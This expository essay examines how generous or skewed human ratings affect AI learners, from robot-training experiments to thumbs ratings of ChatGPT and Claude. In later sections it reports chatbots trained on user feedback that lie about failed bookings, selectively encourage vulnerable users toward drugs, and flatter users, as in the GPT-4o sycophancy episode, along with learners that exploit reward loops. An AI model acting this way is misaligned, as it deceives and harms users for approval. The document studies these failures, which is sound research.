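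*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings for administrative decisions, such as pay rises, were on average a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or employee development. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, an employee who would get an average rating for research gets an administrative rating higher than about 63% of the research ratings.

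Because the experimenters set the purpose of the ratings, better employees are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the gap is measured against the other set of ratings, which may also be generous, so the experiments measure how much leniency the consequences add, not the total leniency. Jawahar and Williams cite a 1992 review which concluded that American companies normally rate employees at the top end of the scale.

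Managers may inflate a rating that has consequences because they want to get someone a pay rise, avoid giving bad news or motivate a poor performer. Some inflate the ratings of people they like or want to keep loyal. Students rating invented employees in a laboratory have little reason to do any of this. Consistent with this explanation, the gap was larger in real workplaces, among practising managers and for real subordinates.

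An earlier analysis of nine studies had suggested the opposite, with a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations for fictional employees described on paper and 0.26 for people whose behaviour the raters had observed. But the larger figure is unreliable because it came from only two studies.

A low rating doesn't reduce a robot's pay, so this cause should matter less for AI systems than for employees. Sophie's players earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake by itself, but a more generous rating would not raise their pay unless it also helped the robot learn. A paid annotator who rates a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as a manager who fills in a confidential research form. If annotators are still lenient, they are probably not trying to protect the chatbot, though they might be trying to protect their own careers if they think their employer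 wants high scores.

### Vague labels and low expectations

Raters can only be generous if the scale allows it. Jawahar and Williams discuss studies that compared an ordinary graphic scale, on which the manager marks a point between poor and excellent, with formats that are harder to inflate. Psychologists introduced one of these, the forced-choice scale, to prevent deliberate inflation. The rater has to choose among set descriptions of the employee and can't easily tell which is the most flattering. In the few studies that used both kinds of format, the purpose of the rating affected scores on the graphic scales more.

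In a 1985 comparison of rating formats, Greene, Bernardin and Abbott concluded that the format makes little difference when ratings are for research, but may matter when they are for administrative decisions. This suggests that vague labels make it easier for people to be generous when they already have a reason to be, but don't make people generous by themselves.

The trainers of robots and game characters used labels at least as vague. Nobody told Sophie's players how good an action had to be to earn a reward of 0.5. In the threshold model, a player could set the boundary between praise and criticism almost anywhere, and someone who thought the robot needed encouragement could set it low without breaking any instruction.

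Low expectations could also make people rate generously. A person who expects a machine to be hopeless may be impressed when a Tetris block lands in a reasonable place, even if the game is going badly. This would account for the eight Tetris trainers' generous ratings, but so would most of the other explanations. To test it, researchers would have to give people different expectations of the same learner and compare their ratings, which none of these experiments did. If low expectations are the cause, ratings should become less generous as people get used to a more capable system and expect more of it.

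### Praise meant for the next action

Reinforcement learning treats a reward as a judgment of what the learner has just done, but many of Sophie's players used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. The game let players attach a reward to a particular object, and the instructions described this as feedback. For eight players, fewer than half of these rewards were about the last object the robot had used. In interviews, many players said they had used these rewards to show the robot which object to use or avoid next.

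Thomaz and colleagues looked for a case where a reward could only be guidance. When the robot stands at the shelf and the bowl or tray there is still empty, the robot has not yet done anything useful with that object, so a reward for it must mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards of this kind.

This can make ratings look generous even when nobody has judged the behaviour generously. If the robot has just put down the spoon for no reason and the player rewards the bowl, the learning algorithm counts that as praise for putting down the spoon. Guidance may also tend to be positive, because when only one of five objects is the right one to pick up next, praising it takes one message instead of the four needed to rule out the others.

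But guidance can also be negative. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, which describes how a robot can learn from both kinds of feedback, gives the example of an observer who reacts with strong disapproval to what a child and a dog are about to do, before either has done anything wrong. Whether guidance adds more praise or more criticism therefore depends on the task. It probably adds praise in a kitchen with one useful object at each step, but may add mostly warnings near a staircase.

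Sophie's players also used object rewards less as the game went on, because they had worked out that these rewards had no effect of their own. Many said that object rewards didn't seem to work, and the algorithm did treat them like any other reward.

### Using the signal that works

People might avoid punishment for the same reason. Thomaz and colleagues point out that a typical learner doesn't react immediately to a negative reward. The robot can seem to be ignoring the criticism, so the player may see little point in sending more. They proposed having the robot undo its last action after a negative reward, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up, so that the player would see that the criticism had an effect.

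If this explanation is right, people should punish more when punishment visibly works better than praise. Knox and Stone found some evidence in an experiment where they asked 42 people on Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, using one key for reward and another for punishment. They randomly assigned people to learners that differed in how much weight they gave future rewards, from none to as much as immediate rewards.

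Two thirds of the trainers gave mostly positive rewards, including all ten whose learners gave future rewards no weight and five of the eight whose learners gave them the next-lowest weight. But more than half of the 14 trainers whose learners weighted future rewards fully or almost fully gave mostly negative rewards. One trainer, whose learner was between these extremes, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

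Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups contained different kinds of people. The balance of praise and criticism depends partly on the learner, so a trainer who praises one robot generously may be harsh with another. The count of 45 out of 46 may therefore not hold for other kinds of learner, because all those trainers had learners that considered only immediate reward.

We can be less sure that the trainers changed because they noticed which key worked. The learners that gave more weight to the future also performed worse, so they may have deserved more criticism. However, poor performance did not reliably make trainers negative. Within each group, every learner that never reached the water received more praise relative to punishment than any that reached it.

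## What generous ratings do to a learner

Generosity does little harm if the rater adds the same amount to every rating and the task takes only one step. Suppose a chatbot answers a single question and receives a reward R. Its policy gives each possible answer a a probability π(a). A common family of algorithms, called policy gradient methods, changes the policy on average in the direction

E[R(a) ∇ log π(a)]

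Here ∇ log π(a) is the change in the policy's settings that would make answer a more likely, and E is the average over the answers the chatbot might give. If the rater adds a constant c to every reward, the direction gains an extra term:

c E[∇ log π(a)] = c Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = c Σ ∇π(a) = c ∇1 = 0

The term is zero because the answers' probabilities sum to 1. No change to the policy can make every answer more likely at once, so raising every rating by the same amount has no effect on average.

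Adding a constant to every rating changes the individual updates but not their average. Suppose the chatbot has two equally likely answers and a single setting, the log-odds of giving the first one. If the fair rewards are +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second, every rating moves the setting by 0.25 towards the first answer, whichever answer the chatbot gave. If the rater adds 4 to both, a rating of the first answer moves the setting by +2.25 and a rating of the second moves it by −1.75. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is now 2, so the standard error doesn't fall to the size of the average until there are 64 ratings. Subtracting a baseline of 4 from each rating makes every update 0.25 again.

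### When the learner can choose how long to take

A robot's task usually takes many steps, and the learner adds up the rewards from all of them. It weights them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. Over T steps, a constant c added to every reward therefore adds

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

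or simply cT when γ is 1. If every attempt takes the same number of steps, this is just another constant and does no harm. But if the robot's behaviour affects T, a positive c rewards it for taking longer.

Suppose a fair trainer gives a robot −1 for every step it takes to put a cup in the cupboard. With no discounting (γ = 1), a 20-step delivery totals −20 and a 40-step delivery −40, so the robot learns to be quick. If the trainer adds 1.5 to every reward, the totals become +10 and +20. The robot then earns more by delivering the cup slowly, and the most by never delivering it.

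Even when the discount factor γ is below 1, the total discounted reward can be large. An average reward of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 for a robot that never finishes.

A trainer who rewards correct actions and ignores mistakes can produce that average without overrating anything. Such a trainer might give +1 for each step towards the cupboard and nothing for a step away from it, so a robot that steps back and forth collects 0.5 per step. When it is one step from the cupboard, it can finish and take the final reward, or step back and approach again. Finishing is the better choice only if the final reward is at least γ/(1 − γ²), which gives these values:

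| Discount factor γ | Final reward needed to make the robot finish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 |
| 1 | No reward is large enough |

If each press of a reward key counts as 1, an enthusiastic trainer might press it five times when the cup arrives, but is very unlikely to press it fifty times.

A chatbot that gets one rating per answer doesn't have this problem, because the constant counts only once, however long the answer is. If its developers add up the ratings from every turn of a conversation, the constant counts once per turn, which favours long conversations.

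### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour with a positive total reward a positive circuit. They first looked for these circuits in the mountain car task, using the recorded rewards of the 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. They trained a separate reward model on each person's rewards, then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm with each model for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors. An attempt ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps.

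With γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible result, a car that never reached the top in time, and 18 of them did so with γ = 0.99. The learners with γ = 1 often did well at first and then quickly got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of them after training, and each repeated roughly the same loop until time ran out.

The failing cars had still maximised the reward. For 16 of the 19 reward models, every discount factor that led to the worst performance also earned more predicted human reward per attempt than any discount factor that led to better performance. The other three models departed from this pattern only slightly.

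The 19 people, however, had trained a learner that considered only immediate reward. They might have given different rewards to a car that started going in circles. Knox and Stone's maze experiment addresses this. In it, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find water, and each person trained a learner that used the discount factor being tested. The robot needed at least 19 moves to reach the water, and the session ended when it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

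Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. Robots that ignored future reward (γ = 0) were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but with ten people in one group and eight in the other, only a large difference would have reached significance.

After the training, Knox and Stone searched each person's reward model for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83%). Their earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, gives the same count, so the 86.6% in the later article's preview of its results is probably a slip. A robot that maximised reward under any of these 35 models with γ = 1 would never go to the water.

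Trainers could not reliably avoid the problem by being strict. Half of those who gave mostly negative rewards still created a positive circuit, because over-praising one corner of the maze is enough to create one. All seven trainers who avoided the problem gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment.

### Short horizons and tasks that never end

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. With γ = 0 the learner picks whichever action it expects the trainer to rate highest now, so rewards never add up over a loop. Programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, but in most earlier projects that used human rewards, researchers had chosen values between 0 and 0.9, apparently without noticing the pattern. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted 13% as much as an immediate one.

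The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every move. A learner that considers only the next reward can learn which way to turn in each cell of the maze, but not that the goal is to reach the water.

Knox and Stone's other remedy keeps the long horizon and removes the end of the task. When the robot reaches the water, it reappears at the start and keeps collecting rewards, which the learner attributes to having reached the water. Every policy now runs forever, so a constant c added to each reward raises every policy's value by c/(1 − γ) and no longer affects which is best. In the cupboard example, a robot that steps back and forth still averages 0.5 per step, but one that keeps delivering cups averages at least 1.

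Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 people. Success no longer fell as the discount factor γ rose from 0 to 0.99, and the highest rate of full success was at 0.99. As expected, the long horizon also helped robots adapt when the maze changed. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route, blocked it near the water and left another way open. Of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99, nine still found the water, compared with one of 14 trained with γ = 0.9 and none trained with lower values.

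This success depended on the maze having only 30 cells, which let the algorithm re-estimate the value of every cell about 40 times between moves. In a larger task, a learner has to concentrate on the situations it can soon reach, and generous rewards then cause a different problem. The learner starts by valuing every cell at zero. Praise raises its estimates for the cells around it, while distant cells stay at zero, so it stays where it is. It never gets near the goal, so the trainer never has a chance to praise it there.

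Knox and Stone tested this with an algorithm that mainly updates nearby cells. In the never-ending version of the maze, the median robot using it took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the algorithm that updated every cell. Removing the end of the task did not significantly improve the local algorithm's performance. In mountain car, where they also used a local algorithm, removing the end helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance still fell sharply at the highest values.

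Another remedy could be to lower all the rewards until no loop has a positive total. However, this requires knowing that every way of ending the task is good. A robot that loses reward with every step will head for the nearest ending, even if that is a fall down the stairs. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative rewards for this reason. In their last experiment they put a pit closer to the start than the water, and the never-ending version with the thorough algorithm again worked best.

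When the task ended at the pit or the water, the thorough algorithm did worse than the local one, and significantly fewer of its sessions reached the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that the local algorithm did better because it was less able to find the positive circuits. A more capable optimiser can thus make generous rewards more harmful. They recommend short horizons for present applications and leave long ones to research.

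### What the ceiling removes

The argument about constants depends on every rating being able to rise, but a 5 on a five-star scale cannot go any higher. Lower thresholds therefore raise the ratings and also bring them closer together.

We can use the threshold model to estimate how much information this loses. We start with the best thresholds for five categories, −1.24, −0.38, 0.38 and 1.24, and lower all four by the same amount. The answer being rated has average quality, 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the results, which are an illustration and not a measurement of real raters. As before, the information kept is the precision of an estimate of quality as a share of what exact readings would give.

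| Thresholds lowered by | Average answer gets a 5 | Information kept | Ratings needed to match 100 exact readings | Rise in average rating if quality rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 92% | 109 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 72% | 138 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 90% | 36% | 275 | 0.11 |

When raters are moderately generous and give the top rating 60% of the time, a trainer needs only about a quarter more ratings than with well-placed thresholds. The number needed doubles as the share of top ratings rises from 60% to 90%. At 90%, about nine tenths of the remaining information comes from the one rating in ten that isn't a 5, so a few careless low ratings can badly distort the feedback.

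A learner that improves by 2.5 units while its raters stay the same gets exactly the ratings in the last row. A scale that works well for a beginner can therefore stop working because the learner has improved. Subtracting a baseline or rescaling the rewards cannot recover the difference between two answers that both got a 5.

### When every answer in a group gets a 5

Ties are especially harmful to methods that compare answers to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a language model writes several answers, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage, a measure of how much better it is than the others. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any constant that a rater adds to all the rewards. But if all the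 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

With the thresholds lowered by 1.5, four independent answers of average quality have a 13% chance of all getting a 5. With the thresholds lowered by 2.5, the chance is 64% for four answers and 41% for eight. Answers of different quality can also tie. If one of the four is a full unit better than the others, the chance that all four get a 5 rises from 64% to 71%.

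A learner also learns less from a group of answers that nearly all get the same rating. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the update for two-valued rewards. If k of G answers get the higher reward, the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight answers with thumbs ratings, this gives 0.5 when four get a thumbs up, 0.33 when seven do and 0 when all eight do.

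*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the same property as an advantage, because training concentrates on prompts that the model gets right only some of the time. That is reasonable when a program checks maths answers, since a model that gets all eight right has little left to learn from the prompt. With a generous rater, eight top ratings are much weaker evidence that the answers are good.

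One recent training run may have failed because of such ties. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on 30 prompts learned nothing, and the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They point out that a model with safety instructions may refuse a harmful request eight times out of eight and get the full reward each time. But they did not report how many groups were tied, so ties are only a plausible explanation.

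Developers can discard tied groups and draw new prompts, as some do when a program checks the answers. This wastes more work when people supply the ratings, because they have already rated the discarded answers. If every answer gets the top rating in 64% of groups, developers need about 2.8 times as many ratings to get the same number of usable groups.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes replacing the group's average with a fixed reference point, so that a correct answer always counts as +1 and an incorrect one as −1. A group of eight correct answers then affects the policy again. But if a generous rater gave all eight answers a thumbs up, this method would reinforce them equally, including any bad ones. The learner could distinguish good answers from bad ones only over many groups, as the bad ones occasionally got a thumbs down.

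### Small differences slow learning

Learning can also be slow when ratings differ only slightly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen even when a reward model ranks answers correctly, if it gives similar scores to the answers a language model is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to improve the language model by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

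In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. They used an existing reward model in place of human judgment, which let them build another that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave both answers nearly the same score. The language model improved significantly more slowly with this reward model than with ones that ranked only about 60% to 66% of pairs of its answers correctly. With enough training on the less accurate reward models, however, the language model's true quality levelled off sooner and could fall, because it learned to exploit their errors.

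A rating ceiling is worse than this low-variance reward model in one respect, because it also removes the ranking among answers rated 5. The experiment more closely resembles a scale that uses most of its range for bad behaviour. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Similarly, a scale on which 1 to 4 describe different kinds of failure may suit a beginner but give a competent learner very little information.

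### Coarse, noisy and skewed ratings of translations

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested several faults of human ratings on the same learners. They trained one system to translate TED talks from German into English and another from Chinese into English. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences and received one simulated rating per translation.

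The undistorted rating was the translation's BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely it matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues distorted these scores in three ways and reported the effect of each separately. They rounded the scores to between 2 and 11 levels. They added noise that imitated the disagreement among real raters, which they estimated from 7,200 sentences that several people rated. They also raised each score s to a power ρ, which makes ratings generous when ρ is below 1 and harsh when above 1.

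With exact scores, the average BLEU score rose by 2.82 points out of 100 for German and 1.08 for Chinese. The table shows how the distortions changed these gains.

| Distortion | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Fewer than six levels | Smaller gain with each reduction, but still at least a point with two levels |
| Noise with 20% of the human variance | None |
| Noise with all of the human variance | About 30% smaller |
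| Most generous ratings (ρ = 0.25) | 7% smaller for German, unchanged for Chinese |
| Harshest ratings (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller, with the largest loss for Chinese |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that variance in the ratings did the most damage, and the systems got worse quickly when the researchers raised it above the human level. Averaging five independent ratings of each translation would reduce the human variance to a fifth, a level that did no harm in this experiment, but would require five times as many ratings.

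The baseline explains much of the system's tolerance for generous ratings. This baseline was the rating predicted by a second network, which trained alongside the translation system and used the source sentence and the words translated so far. The algorithm subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. With ρ = 0.25, a German translation that scores 0.38 gets a rating of 0.79. The second network had learned from undistorted scores, so its predictions started too low. Once they had risen to match the generous ratings, a translation again had to be better than predicted to earn a positive signal. There was also no risk of positive circuits, because each translation gets a single rating regardless of length.

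A baseline can correct the general level of the ratings, but not the differences between them. Around 0.33, the average starting score of the Chinese translations, the most generous ratings shrink a small improvement to 57% of its true size, while the harshest (ρ = 4) shrink it to 14%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results with ρ = 4 to this weak signal. The harshest ratings also weight improvements unevenly, counting the same small improvement 27 times as much for a translation that scores 0.6 as for one that scores 0.2.

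The experiment may understate the risk of generous ratings for a good learner, because most of the translations scored well below 0.5, far from the ceiling. Around a score of 0.9, the most generous ratings would shrink a small improvement to 27% of its size, and the harshest would almost triple it.

Generosity also matters more when the scale is coarse. With six levels and ρ = 0.25, every translation with a true score between 0.24 and 0.66 gets the same rating, 0.8. Without generosity, the same translations would fall into three levels. Testing rounding and generosity separately cannot reveal this loss, although real star ratings are often both coarse and generous.

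### Later tests with language models

More recent experiments also show that coarse rewards need not hold a learner back. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) compared rewards with two, four, six and eight levels for a model that finds the right place on a computer screen. Averaged over three benchmarks, the scores were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8 respectively.

*CoRPO* (2025) compared a coarse reward scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with a fine one of whole numbers from 0 to 10. On tasks like those in training, the average score over 16 attempts was 0.56 with the coarse scale and 0.37 with the fine one. The score for the best of 16 attempts fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The coarse scale also had negative values and a gap in the middle, so the number of levels may not fully explain the difference.

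*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why fine distinctions can do harm. A reward model may give very different scores to equally good answers, and the learner then learns from differences that don't matter. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

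Their remedy groups answers whose scores are too close to distinguish, given the reward model's uncertainty, and replaces each score with its group's rank. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on the original and the grouped scores of four reward models. The grouped scores were better by more than one standard deviation in ten of the 24 comparisons on maths and instruction-following, and not significantly worse in any. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per condition. In one comparison, the average maths score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after a single run broke down, and this did not count as significantly worse.

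The position of the boundaries mattered as well as their number. When Viswanathan and colleagues split each prompt's answers at the median score, the share of good answers that clearly outscored bad ones fell from 99% to 68% for one reward model. Their grouping method kept it at 97%. The grouping method draws new boundaries for each batch of answers, so the boundaries move up as the learner improves. A generous person's threshold for a 5 may stay fixed, and then almost everything a good learner does gets a 5.

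## Star and thumb ratings from users of AI assistants

Experimenters recruit their raters, tell them what to judge and usually pay them. Chatbot users come for a recipe or a working spreadsheet formula, and rate an answer only if they feel like it. They usually see one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with. If they asked because they didn't know, they often can't tell whether the answer is right. A thumbs up may then mean that the exchange was quick and pleasant, or that the chatbot agreed with the user.

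Companies want these ratings anyway. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the ratings cost the company nothing, serve its commercial interest in satisfied users and could help it tailor a chatbot to each person.

### Who presses the button

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 6,000 satisfy the user and 4,000 disappoint. If most users don't rate the answers, the share of thumbs up depends heavily on which users do, even when every rating is honest.

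| Satisfied users who rate | Disappointed users who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 240 | 40 | 86% |
| 2% | 2% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 1% | 4% | 60 | 160 | 27% |

The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down is the ratio of satisfied to disappointed users, multiplied by the ratio of their response rates. In the first row that is 1.5 × 4, or six thumbs up for every thumbs down (86% positive). The same 86% could come from a chatbot that satisfies 92% of its users, if disappointed users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

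Satisfied and disappointed users may leave ratings at different rates. This does limited harm to a learner if those rates are the same for every kind of answer, because better answers still get a higher share of thumbs up. The harm is greater when the answer affects who responds. Suppose a plain style satisfies 70% of users and a warm, chatty style satisfies 60%. Disappointed users rate 1% of the time with either style, but satisfied users rate 2% of the plain answers and 6% of the warm ones, because thanking a friendly chatbot feels natural. Out of 10,000 answers in each style, the plain style gets 140 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, and the warm style gets 360 and 40. The warm style satisfies fewer people but has a higher share of thumbs up, 90% against 82%. If a thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1, it also gets almost three times as much total reward.

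### How ChatGPT's users rate it

In a sample of about 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers from June 2024 to June 2025, 86% of the ratings were thumbs up. The sample covered one in 10,000 conversations and included a rated answer only if the user then sent another message, so it left out anyone who pressed thumbs down and closed the window. A chatbot that disappoints four users in ten would also get 86% thumbs up if satisfied users were four times as likely to rate as disappointed ones (first row of the table).

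OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also tried to estimate satisfaction without relying on the buttons. It used an automated classifier to label interactions good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

The classifier is a weak measure. On 149 test messages, its agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.20. The classifier's labels do partly track the thumb ratings. After a thumbs up, it was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad, while after a thumbs down the two labels were about equally likely.

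Even if the rise in good interactions is real, the answers may not have improved. Requests for information or advice got better reactions than requests to carry out a task, and people's use of ChatGPT was shifting from tasks towards information and advice. That shift alone would have raised the ratio somewhat.

Ratings also varied by subject. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one when people talked about themselves or played games, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. One plausible reason is that a user can see at once that code doesn't run or a picture is wrong, while a sympathetic reply has no obvious way to fail. A developer who trains only on answers with a thumbs up will therefore have too much friendly conversation and too little debugging in the training data, unless they correct for subject.

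### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

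OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

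OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account includes an experiment that trained the same model with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

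Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the new signal has 15% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4 points. If the developers add two such signals at 15% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give the real weights.

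OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as its training. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. The users in this trial liked the update, but if people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

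Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when trial results are good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. It did not say it would stop training on thumb ratings, although it had said in its first account that it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

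### Training on thumbs alone

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, so an experiment that changes only the feedback is easier to interpret. Williams and colleagues had published one the previous November. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models simulate its users and rate its answers. They treated the highest-rated conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated as thumbs down, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

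In one task, the chatbot had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This could work on users who weren't unusually gullible, as long as they judged the chatbot by what it told them.

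In another task, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% offered little protection because the chatbot can adapt its replies to what each user has said, so it can gain reward from a small group without losing any from the rest.

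A company that watches only the overall approval rate might never notice. If that 2% went from approving half the answers to all of them, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which looks like a modest improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original either.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had a second language model discard conversations that looked harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, which the filter was worse at catching.

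The main weakness of this work is that the researchers simulated the users and chose what those users would reward. It shows what a learner does with exploitable ratings, but not how often real users give them. The models were also small by current standards, although the effect appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model too. Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, but an answer that would fool most people can still fool them.

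### Approval of answers that may harm the user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting her beliefs about reality, making moral judgments for her, or making personal decisions for her. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that her neighbours were spying on her, declare her partner toxic, or write a break-up message for her to send word for word.

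Even the most common severe kind, distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

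The pattern changed when the harm seemed to have happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average, but users who had acted on Claude's words or moral judgments against their own values gave far fewer. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because the signs of a harmful action often included the user's regret, while someone who believes a conspiracy theory usually doesn't know that anything went wrong. This is also the practical problem with thumb ratings given during a conversation, since they can reflect only the harm that the user has noticed by then.

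The comparison doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering answers, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate more generously than people who don't. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't be only that conversations about relationships get more thumbs up than conversations about code, but differences between people who discuss the same subject could still explain some of it.

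Self-selection also complicates the study's other finding from the rated conversations, that the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that as a chatbot makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will rate it to complain about them. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about basic mistakes and 20 conversations with disempowerment potential. If the complaints fall by half and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 2.5%.

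How much users' preferences affect a chatbot depends on the steps between their thumb ratings and its training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so on these prompts the reward model neither reproduced nor counteracted users' apparent preference for such replies.

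### Star ratings on eBay

User ratings can also mislead a learner that has no opportunity to flatter anyone, such as a translation system. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) worked with ratings of product titles that a machine had translated from English for Spanish-speaking shoppers on eBay. When shoppers moved the mouse over a title, they saw the original and an invitation to rate the translation from one to five stars.

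Shoppers left about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 translated titles, and 58% of the titles averaged five stars. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another, at 0.12 on the chance-corrected scale, so some of the mismatch came from noise in the experts' ratings.

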